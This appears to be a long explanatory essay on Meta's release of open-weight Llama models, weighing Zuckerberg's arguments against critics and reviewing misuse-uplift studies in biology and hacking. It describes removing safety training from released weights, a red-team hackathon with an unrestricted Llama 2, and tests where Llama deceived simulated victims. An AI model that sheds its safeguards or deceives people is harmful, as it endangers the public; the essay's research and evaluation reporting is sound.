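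This limits what the community can contribute. People outside Meta can adapt Llama, compress it and build tools for it, but they can't turn Llama 2 into Llama 3.1 by further training. Zuckerberg more or less agreed when Patel asked whether a country with a lot of computing power could keep improving a published model. He thought it could up to a point, but would then need the next generation. He called the jump between generations "a big step function". A developer who chooses Llama over GPT-4o doesn't depend on OpenAI but still has to wait for Meta to release the next version.

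One reply is that a developer's existing copy keeps working whatever Meta decides, which OpenAI's customers can't count on. Another is that Meta published a good deal besides the weights. Ball praised the Llama 3.1 paper for describing how Meta chose its data and what went wrong when 16,000 chips worked in parallel. He cited Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and estimated that the paper alone may have moved open AI development forward by three to nine months. That would help developers everywhere, including those whom safety researchers would rather slow down.

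### Does transparency prevent accidents?

Zuckerberg distinguished unintentional harm, which the people running a system did not want, from intentional harm, which someone uses a model to cause on purpose. Examples of unintentional harm include bad medical advice and, at the extreme, a system that copies itself or pursues its goals at humanity's expense. He thought that most worries about AI, including most of the catastrophic ones, concerned unintentional harm, and that open models should be "significantly safer" in this respect because many people can examine them. He wrote that open-source software has historically been more secure for the same reason.

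Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has objected that weights are nothing like source code. Programmers can find mistakes in code by reading it, but nobody can do this with the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1. Any dangerous tendencies a model has are spread across its weights in a form people mostly can't read, so a million people could have the file without any of them finding the fault.

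I think Hinton is right about reading, but there are other ways to study a model.

Researchers who hold the weights can record what happens inside the model as it answers, or retrain it to find out which abilities its safety training was hiding. Ball noted that Llama 3.1 was the first frontier model on which they could do this with full access. The senators had accepted the same point in their letter. Openness therefore helps specialists find problems, though more slowly than a programmer finds a bug.

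Flaws are harder to fix in an open model than in open-source software. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, the maintainers fix the code and most users install the fix. Zuckerberg told Patel that this lets the world "get upgraded together pretty quickly". Meta can publish a corrected Llama, but the old copies stay in circulation.

Zuckerberg's argument about outside scrutiny is weakest for the catastrophic scenarios he said it covered. Scrutiny works best against frequent, mild harms. If Llama gives bad advice about a medicine, users will report it and Meta can improve the next model. But if people suddenly lost control of a very capable system, the first clear report might come after the disaster. Publishing the weights also increases the number of groups that could cause such an accident by training the model further.

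### Search engines as the baseline

Zuckerberg proposed judging the risk of intentional harm by whether a model makes more harm possible than what people can quickly find through Google, since developers train models on information already on the internet. Researchers call this difference the marginal risk of a release. Siegler took him to mean that, for safety purposes, AI is much like a search engine.

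The test is sensible, and using a search engine as the standard makes it stricter than it might have been. If Meta had instead compared each new model with the open models already available, the standard would have shifted as new models came out, and a long series of small steps could have added up to a large danger without any release failing.

A model trained on public data could still be more dangerous than a search engine. In April, Patel gave the example of someone showing a model a petri dish and being told why their smallpox sample didn't grow and what to change. Every fact in the answer might be on the internet, but a search engine would not have diagnosed the failure. A good enough model could give an amateur the kind of help that an experienced colleague would, which a library can't. Patel thought the models at the time were very far from this and more like Google.

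He then asked how Meta could prevent it, given that people can remove a published model's safety training. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, agreeing that it was an issue. In the July essay he went further and acknowledged that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms from public information. So he and his critics agreed that the comparison with Google would eventually fail, but disagreed about how soon and about what would protect people afterwards.

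### Can large institutions keep small attackers in check?

Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large companies could use their far greater computing power to run more of them and stop bad actors who had less. He said Meta already protected its social networks this way.

He explained the idea to Patel with a thought experiment about computer security. Someone who travelled back a year or two with a list of the security holes discovered since could break into almost any system. A very capable AI might be able to find today's undiscovered holes, which would make a single attacker using it just as dangerous. But if banks and hospitals had a similar AI, they could find and close the holes first, and an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often.

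One objection is that large institutions such as governments and banks don't need Meta to publish its models, because they could defend themselves with strong closed models used under contract. A free download most helps people whom no company would accept as customers, including some of the attackers Zuckerberg wanted to restrain. He also told Patel that Meta fights misinformation with AI systems "smarter than the adversarial ones". Once attackers can download the same model, Meta loses that advantage and has to rely on computing power alone.

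Open models can help defenders that contracts with companies like OpenAI don't reach. A small hospital or a university in a poor country may find it easier to get protection from free software than from OpenAI, and security companies can use open models to build that protection for them. This is a real benefit in computer security, where a defender can install a fix within hours.

Patel pressed Zuckerberg on biology, a harder case, asking whether the rest of the world would just develop vaccines very quickly. Zuckerberg returned to software, and when Patel asked again, he replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He did not explain how more computing power would stop an infection, but said developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. He also said that a sufficiently bad actor with no opposing AI to balance him "could be a risk".

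Spam filtering is easy for a large defender in some ways. Every public post on Facebook passes through Meta's computers, so Meta can check it before it spreads. If a few bad posts get through, little is lost, and Meta can use them to improve the filter. Meta also runs the software it needs to change to improve its defence. A biological virus, however, spreads between people without passing through anyone's server, and a single failure to stop it could cause a pandemic.

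Defending against a pandemic also depends on things that computing power can't speed up much. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the time in between went on trials and manufacturing. An attacker needs to make a laboratory procedure work once, whereas the defenders have to vaccinate hundreds of millions of people.

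Screening DNA orders is the one part of biology that looks more like spam filtering. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and AI could improve those checks. But an attacker can look for a company that doesn't check, and the companies that do could use a closed model instead of an open one. Zuckerberg's argument seems good for spam, fairly good for hacking and poor for biological weapons, which worry his critics most.

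### Would China get the models anyway?

Zuckerberg treated hostile states separately, because they have plenty of computing power. He argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent a theft. In his view, closing the models would leave them in the hands of a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without.

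If he was right about security, the natural conclusion is that AI companies should improve it, not that they should publish their models. Theft also does less damage than publication. It takes time and may fail, and a government that succeeds has reasons to keep its copy to itself. Publication gives the model to every government, company and criminal on the same day.

The best reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that protecting a company against a determined state could take years, slow its research and require it to vet its staff, and the secret might still leak. If China would have the model in six months anyway, secrecy would only delay it by six months, and it is fair to ask what anyone would do with that time. The delay might be very valuable if defenders used it to prepare for a dangerous capability, though with Llama 3.1 there was probably little to prepare for. Zuckerberg's argument gets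 weaker as models become more dangerous, because both the delay and the security become more valuable.

Zuckerberg also hoped that openness would give America and its allies a lasting lead. But Chinese developers can download an open model on the day of release, so it is hard to see how releasing it would keep them behind, unless Americans are consistently better at using it. By early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had published strong models, Zuckerberg was instead arguing, in remarks quoted by Constellation Research, that there would be a global open-source standard and that it should be American. This argument is easier to defend because it concerns whose model other countries adopt and doesn't depend on staying ahead of China.

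### LeCun's case against concentrated control

Yann LeCun had already been arguing for open models at Meta before the essay, on different grounds. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, who both came to oppose publishing the most powerful models.

In interviews and posts in 2023 and 2024, LeCun argued that people would soon get almost everything they read through AI assistants. He thought that if a few companies on the American west coast owned all the assistants, they would have enormous influence over what the world knows and thinks. People speak thousands of languages and disagree about politics and religion, and he didn't believe any single company could serve them all fairly. He wanted open models that people in any country could adapt, much as volunteers write Wikipedia in their own languages. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google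 DeepMind and Anthropic of encouraging fears that would lead to regulation and leave a few companies in control of AI.

This argument would hold even if defenders could not beat attackers and openness cost Meta money, but it does rely on a judgement about danger. LeCun thought that language models were far from human-level intelligence and would not reach it by growing larger, so he saw little to fear in publishing them. Someone who expects much more capable systems soon could accept everything he said about culture and still want to withhold some models.

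It's also unclear how much power open weights take away from large companies. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so Meta would still choose what went into Llama, and everyone else would start from its choices. Further training can change a model's tone and the opinions it expresses, and can improve its performance in a neglected language, which is much more than users of a closed model can do. But an assistant in Swahili or Welsh doesn't have to be a frontier model, and much of the variety LeCun wanted could come from models much less capable than those that worried Bengio.

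Zuckerberg shared the fear of concentration and extended it beyond culture. He told Patel that he stayed up at night worrying less about an AI that did something bad than about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a government or a company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay. Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially smarter than people. If nobody can, it matters less who owns it, so the argument about concentration is strongest for AI that is powerful but still obeys its owner.

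### Dean Ball's favourable reading

Ball was one of the essay's more sympathetic readers. He granted that openness suited Meta's finances, but thought Zuckerberg could also be right that it was good for the world. Meta's financial motive doesn't show whether Zuckerberg's claim is true, and the objections above would apply equally to a charity that published the same weights.

Ball thought the real disagreement was about what AI would become. Zuckerberg, and to some extent Apple, imagined it as a new layer of computing spread across many devices and services, with open and closed models competing and complementing one another. Many people in AI safety, in his view, expected a single, almost godlike superintelligence. Publishing a model resembles publishing an operating system if AI is a layer, but it is closer to publishing the design of a weapon if one system could come to dominate the rest.

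A reader objected in the comments that Ball had made the second group sound as if they wanted a superintelligence to take over. Most of them feared this outcome and were trying to prevent it. The division is also less clear than Ball suggested, because people can worry about Patel's petri dish without believing in superintelligence. A model that was only a good laboratory tutor, and one of many on the market, would be reason enough to worry.

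Ball also questioned the credibility of some safety organisations. They had proposed restrictions that would have covered open models weaker than Llama 3.1, he wrote, and they looked "a bit silly" now that a stronger one was freely available. The same reader replied that most of the worried people they followed had said explicitly that GPT-4-class models did not pose catastrophic risks. Ball expected to hear that the next generation would be the dangerous one. He admitted that this might turn out to be right and said he wondered about it every day.

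## Did the released models make serious harm easier?

Nobody has shown that a Llama model helped anyone cause a catastrophe. The largest experiment on the question found that newer, stronger models gave beginners at most modest help in a biology laboratory. This evidence is reassuring about the models Meta released in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't rule out harm, because most of the studies were small or short and people who run private copies of a model leave few traces.

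People arguing about these releases often conflated two claims: that safeguards can be removed from a model whose weights are public, and that the underlying model is dangerous. Evidence that the safeguards can be removed is not evidence that the model is dangerous, because removing them does not make a model harmful if it contains no dangerous knowledge.

### Removing the safeguards

Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that people could undo a released model's safety training at very low cost. Meta also published base models, which had no safety training.

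Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the altered model on to many users. They add that developers sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it further on ordinary, harmless data.

Closed models can lose their safeguards too, since some companies let customers train them further. But Jeffrey Ladish, who had criticised the original LLaMA release, said in 2024 that the biggest difference between GPT-4o and Llama was that OpenAI could shut down an obviously malicious version of its model, while Meta could not.

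The problem remains unsolved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly developers can safeguard open-weight models. It describes one approach, filtering harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill and can't provide it. This addresses the second claim rather than the first. But filters make mistakes, and the method is hard to apply to very large datasets.

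### The Llama 2 hackathon

Three months after Meta released Llama 2, a group mostly from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried to find out what an unrestricted version could do. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues describe a hackathon with 17 participants, ranging from complete beginners in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers asked them to pretend to be bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They chose this virus because people today have some immunity to it, so it would probably fail to spread.

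Participants put their questions to two versions of Llama 2 70B. One was Meta's chat model with its safety training, labeled "Base" in the paper although it was not a base model in the usual sense. The other was a version that outside developers had altered to answer anything and the researchers had trained further on virology papers. The extra training made no appreciable difference.

The participants had to state their murderous intentions openly, which a real terrorist would be unlikely to do. The researchers required this to simulate a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Llama 2's safety training was far from perfect, but it usually worked against blatant requests, so a blatant request to Llama 2 could stand in for any dangerous request to a better protected model.

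Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Meta's version almost always refused to help them, while the altered version nearly always tried to. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours available, although one person came very close. Several learned that someone with suitable laboratory skills could feasibly obtain it. The researchers asked the altered model for key information that participants had missed, and it could answer each time. The researchers could collect everything they considered necessary in less than an hour.

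That last finding is less alarming because the researchers already knew what to look for. Llama 2 often made up facts and references, and participants wasted a lot of time on them. An expert who knows enough to ignore the false answers has less need of the model.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would give people the means to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards were. They thought the models available at the time had "arguably" not reached the point where uncontrolled access did more harm than good, but they were confident that future models would.

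The study had no group working without a model, so it cannot show how much Llama 2 helped. Participants could also search the web, and people with only a search engine might have learned just as much. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues criticised the paper in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for making no comparison with what was already on the internet.

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated this objection in the paper, replying that they weren't claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere. People routinely ask chatbots about things they could look up, because a chatbot saves them from searching many pages and explains difficult material simply. A would-be attacker could therefore find out quickly whether an idea was practical, and they wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior."

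A model could plausibly matter in this way, but the claim is about speed and convenience, which a comparison group could have tested. The hackathon was better evidence about safeguards, since it compared a model that refused with a version that mostly didn't. The prediction about future models depends mainly on the expectation that AI will keep improving. That expectation was reasonable, but the participants' results could not show how capable a model must be to make an attack much easier.

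### How much does a release add?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to assess such claims. Their 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta, as well as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. They focused on the marginal risk of deliberate misuse, as Zuckerberg later did with his comparison with Google, but they measured it against closed models as well as older technology. Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps:

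1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

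One case examined was the use of AI to find security holes in software. Attackers, who might be lone hackers, small groups or states, already have automated tools for this. They need only one exploitable hole, while defenders have to worry about all of them. But companies can use the same tools to find and fix holes first, put several layers of protection around a system, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

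Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws in code. Some sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this, but it wasn't clear that the tools used open models. Keeping models closed might not help much either. Programmers often have good reasons to ask a model what is wrong with a piece of code, so a company would struggle to pick out the criminals. In their paper, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a sample of code.

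Defenders could also use language models, as Google already did in its malware detection service. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged that the marginal risk was low in early 2024. They said this depended on defenders continuing to have better tools, investing in them and keeping their software up to date, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Zuckerberg made much the same assumption when he argued that large institutions could keep small attackers in check.

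The framework doesn't always support open release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image generators let users without much skill produce pictures of a particular person. Several cases of real harm had already occurred, and good defences were hard to find. This finding supports the senators' complaint about Stable Diffusion but has little bearing on Llama 2, which produces text.

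Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Gopal and colleagues had described the threat clearly and discussed some existing defences, but Kapoor and colleagues thought they had not adequately covered the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis could still be correct, but it did not by itself show that open models had increased the risk of misuse.

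The framework doesn't settle what a developer should do when the evidence is incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues said that it was not a complete method for deciding on releases, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. Much of the argument over Llama was about which side had to prove its case. Weak evidence is a reason to publish for someone who wants proof of harm before restricting a model, but a reason to wait for someone who wants proof of safety before an irreversible step.

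### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports two studies in which Meta compared its largest model with the internet. The studies measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it.

The first study tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helped people hack. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, 31 experienced in attacking computer systems and 31 novices. Each volunteer first tried to break into a simulated system using the internet but no language model, then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. Meta counted how many phases of the attack people completed and found that neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

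This design avoided the main weakness of the hackathon, but every volunteer worked without the model first. Practice on the first challenge could have made the model look more useful than it was, while a harder second challenge could have made it look less useful. Meta could have reduced both problems by having half the volunteers start with the model and by varying the order of the challenges. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also doesn't report how large an improvement the study could reliably have detected.

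Meta also tested whether the models could carry out an attack alone. It gave Llama 3 70B and 405B control of one computer and told them to break into another that had known weaknesses. The models were good at surveying the network and moderately good at identifying weaknesses, but the 70B model failed to break in on all 20 of its attempts and the 405B model on all 23. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on these tests, concluded that Llama 3 did not appear to make cyberattacks significantly more successful than the open web did. Meta still advised cloud companies to run Llama Guard 3, a filter that can block requests for help with an attack.

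A third cybersecurity test bears on Ladish's early warning about personalised fraud. Meta had its models try to deceive simulated victims in conversation, and reported that the 70B model succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts and the 405B model in 14 per cent. But Llama 3 70B also played the victims and judged whether the deception had worked, so the results are weak evidence of how often Llama would fool a person.

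The other uplift study covered chemical and biological weapons. Meta put participants in teams of two and gave them six hours to write a fictitious attack plan, which had to cover every main stage from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no relevant training, and others had some formal training and practical experience.

Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 models connected to web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and software for running calculations. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta found no significant improvement among the teams with Llama, either overall or when it analysed the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon separately. It concluded there was a low risk that releasing the models would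 increase the danger of such attacks.

This test was more realistic than asking the model questions, and the added tools made it more demanding. Meta wrote that it had run a preliminary study to check that the sample would be large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the result deserves. The teams also only had to write a plan. An attacker with a good plan would still have to carry it out, which may be harder.

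### Which version should testers use?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under the name thezvi, objected to these tests soon after the release. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, he argued that Meta needed to give its testers a version without any safety protocols, "because that's the version they will have when it counts". Otherwise, he thought, people could learn little from the results. He thought Meta should ideally also have let testers train the model further and build better tools around it, since attackers could do both after the release.

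He was right about what an open-weight developer should test. If Llama refused some of a team's questions, the team would have got less help from it than an attacker who had removed the refusals. A finding of no uplift could then reflect the model's refusals as well as any lack of useful knowledge. Meta did not state in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it had removed the refusals for either uplift study. The same problem affects some of Meta's other measurements, such as its finding that the 405B model complied with 10.4 per cent of one set of malicious requests to run code. That figure is useful to a company building a product on Llama, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

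Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied to Ladish's concerns at the time that the company had "showed our work". Meta had published its security tests and a paper about them along with the model. This openness had a real advantage, since other researchers could repeat some of the tests on an altered version. But they could do so only after the release, when it was too late to withdraw the model if they found a problem.

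The principle behind Mowshowitz's criticism has since gained wider support. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, scientists from several countries agreed that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover what the model could do if someone maliciously trained it further.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought releasing Llama 3.1 405B was fine. He considered it "99%+ to be safe enough" and expected the direct effects to be good. He based this on what people already knew about models of roughly GPT-4's ability, not on Meta's tests. He expected some spam and phishing, but thought criminals would mostly use smaller models because a slight gain in quality wouldn't be worth the expense of running the largest one.

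His two judgements are consistent. A test that can't detect danger gives no evidence either way, but there may be other good reasons to think a model isn't dangerous. He worried that Meta would use similar tests on a later model that was dangerous, fail to notice the danger, and release the model.

### Larger studies and a laboratory trial

By the end of 2024, several groups had studied whether language models help people plan biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) compares these studies and emphasizes the need for a control group that uses only the internet. An early study with undergraduates suggested that chatbots could help, but did not compare them with the internet. A later study with 45 participants did, and found no statistically significant uplift. Every other study in the survey that made this comparison had the same result.

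An effect can be real even if a study's result isn't statistically significant. When a study has few participants, one or two unusually good performances can change the result, so only a very large benefit will stand out from chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier uplift studies for being short and sometimes having only eight to ten participants.

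Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly gave 77 access to language models as well as the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus, without being taught how. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

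The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

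The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder for beginners than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed. They calculated that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they didn't finish it.

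The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this unplanned analysis after the trial, so it deserves some caution, but it indicates the likely size of the effect better than the count of nine people who completed the core sequence. A modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for beginners like these.

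One possible reason that models which do so well on biology tests didn't help more is that manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. The models also gave wrong answers on some of the more technical problems, and beginners may not have recognised the mistakes. The people who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

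Participants used the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, not Llama, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Those models were about a year newer than Llama 3.1, so if they gave beginners only modest help, Llama 3.1 405B would probably have given them less. This is the best experimental evidence that Mowshowitz was right about the release, although it is indirect.

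That reason also applies mainly to beginners. Trained biologists can ask better questions and spot false answers, so they might get more from the same model. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help or an attacker might fail anyway. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case, since models, tools and people's skill in using them were all improving. Two organisations that funded the trial each had a representative on its advisory board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The researchers said the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

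### Misuse in the real world

There is little direct evidence of serious harm involving Llama models. The Chinese military reportedly used Llama to develop AI tools, which broke Meta's rules, but this does not by itself show that the tools hurt anyone. In July 2024, in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, Ladish said that most of the real attacks he had seen involving language models had used GPT-4. He thought attackers almost always wanted the better model, though they might settle for a slightly weaker one if the best refused too often.

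Ladish expected that with Llama 3.1 405B, attackers might for the first time prefer an open model to a closed one. It came close to GPT-4's abilities, and attackers could adapt it to any purpose without OpenAI monitoring them.

Nobody can easily check whether this happened, because Meta has no records of what people do with private copies. Investigators who find a phishing message may also be unable to tell which model wrote it. If criminals used Llama and GPT-4 equally often, GPT-4 would probably still appear more often in published cases. Ladish's explanation may be right, but some of the same pattern would appear simply because misuse of Llama is harder to see.

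The lack of known catastrophes is somewhat better evidence. A criminal can conceal which model wrote an email, but a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid would be hard to miss, and investigators would try to find out how it happened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, but warns against treating this as proof of safety. Catastrophic attacks are rare with or without AI, so a model could double the yearly chance of one and there might still be none for a long time.

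Earlier fears about language models had also failed to come true. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared large-scale disinformation, and it found no evidence of misuse during that process, as Kapoor and colleagues recount. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions that the next release will bring disaster, but it is weaker evidence that much more capable models would be safe.

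Tse and colleagues argue that running frontier open models and training them further takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the misuse risk comes mostly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote their framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, releases open models and so has an interest in the question. The argument is still reasonable for Llama 3.1 405B, which needs a powerful server. It is less reassuring about future models, because smaller ones keep getting better and computing power can be rented.

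By 2025 some companies were no longer confident that their newest models were harmless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that year that a model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out its having crossed a danger threshold, and they added stronger safeguards as a precaution. A company with a closed model can respond to an uncertain test result by monitoring use more closely and tightening the controls if it learns something new. A company about to publish the weights has to resolve the uncertainty beforehand or accept it permanently. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious thresholds for open releases than for closed ones.

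## How close were the weights to the frontier, and who built on them?

How cautious a developer should be about publishing a model depends on how capable the model is. LeCun wrote publicly that Llama 3.1 405B performed "on par with the best closed models", while Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, described it as "close to matching the state-of-the-art". The paper's more modest wording was more accurate, though the difference was small.

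### Llama 3.1 405B against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Meta compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16 tests. The table shows nine of them, with scores in per cent.

| Test | What it measures | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions on many academic subjects | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
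| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 96.8 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| MGSM | Arithmetic problems in several languages | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| BFCL | Operating other software | 88.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Nexus | Operating other software | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

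Across the 16 tests, Llama beat GPT-4o on nine and lost on seven. It beat Claude on eight, lost on six and tied on one, and Meta had no Claude score for the remaining test. Many of these wins and losses mean little. On HumanEval, for example, the margin of error was nearly five points for each model, more than the gap between Llama and either rival.

Llama's larger gaps were on GPQA, where it was eight points behind Claude, and on the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, where it scored 74.8 per cent against 82.1 for GPT-4o and 85.1 for Claude. It did well at operating other software, but a different rival was weak on each of the two benchmarks for this, BFCL and Nexus.

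Models can also do well on public tests because the questions were in their training data. Meta estimated that its training data contained text similar to 41 per cent of GSM8K, but that this had raised the 405B base model's score by only 1.3 points. Meta's method could not produce a good estimate for MMLU-Pro.

Meta also asked people to compare the models' answers. Mowshowitz's summary was that GPT-4o clearly beat Llama, while Claude lost to Llama on ordinary English conversations. He still planned to keep Claude as his main model, and most users he heard from ranked Llama behind both GPT-4o and Claude. He suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about as much to run as a 70B model, in which case Meta needed a much larger model to get similar results.

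Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.1, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 129.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0, each with an uncertainty of several points. On this evidence, "frontier-level" was a fair description of Meta's model in July 2024. It stayed level with the frontier for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. That model, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scores 136.0.

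Open models had caught up with proprietary models other than o1, but they still trailed o1. Some people nevertheless concluded that the gap had closed for good. That autumn Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, wrote that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more", just after describing o1's early results as stunning.

### The earlier models were further behind

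LLaMA was not close to the frontier. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues reported that the 65B model answered 63.4 per cent of questions correctly on the MMLU benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, and reported a score of 86.4 per cent on the same benchmark.

Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 per cent, about level with GPT-3.5, the older model behind the free version of ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, called it the first open model that approached the frontier. This seems generous, since Epoch's index puts the model 13 points behind the first GPT-4, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues reported that it solved 29.9 per cent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-4.

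### How Epoch measures the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one. In late 2024, Epoch estimated this lag at about a year, as TIME reported. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

Epoch AI later based its estimates on the index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. It counted the time since then as that day's lag, and found an average lag of four months.

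To decide what counted as "significantly better", Epoch recalculated the index many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This rule is lenient, because an open model that is probably a little worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

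In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, for a period that began in January 2023. That average and the 16 months Llama took to match GPT-4 measure different things. The closed frontier rose only about four points on the index in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so when an open model reached GPT-4's level, it had nearly reached the newest closed models too. By the lenient rule, Llama 3.1 405B would probably have had no lag on the day of its release.

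The frontier has moved faster since then, so a lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. The four-month lag in early 2026 corresponded to eight points, about twice the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why other estimates differ

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and concluded that they were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. A shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

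AISI's figure combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was probably longer than the headline range. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of them.

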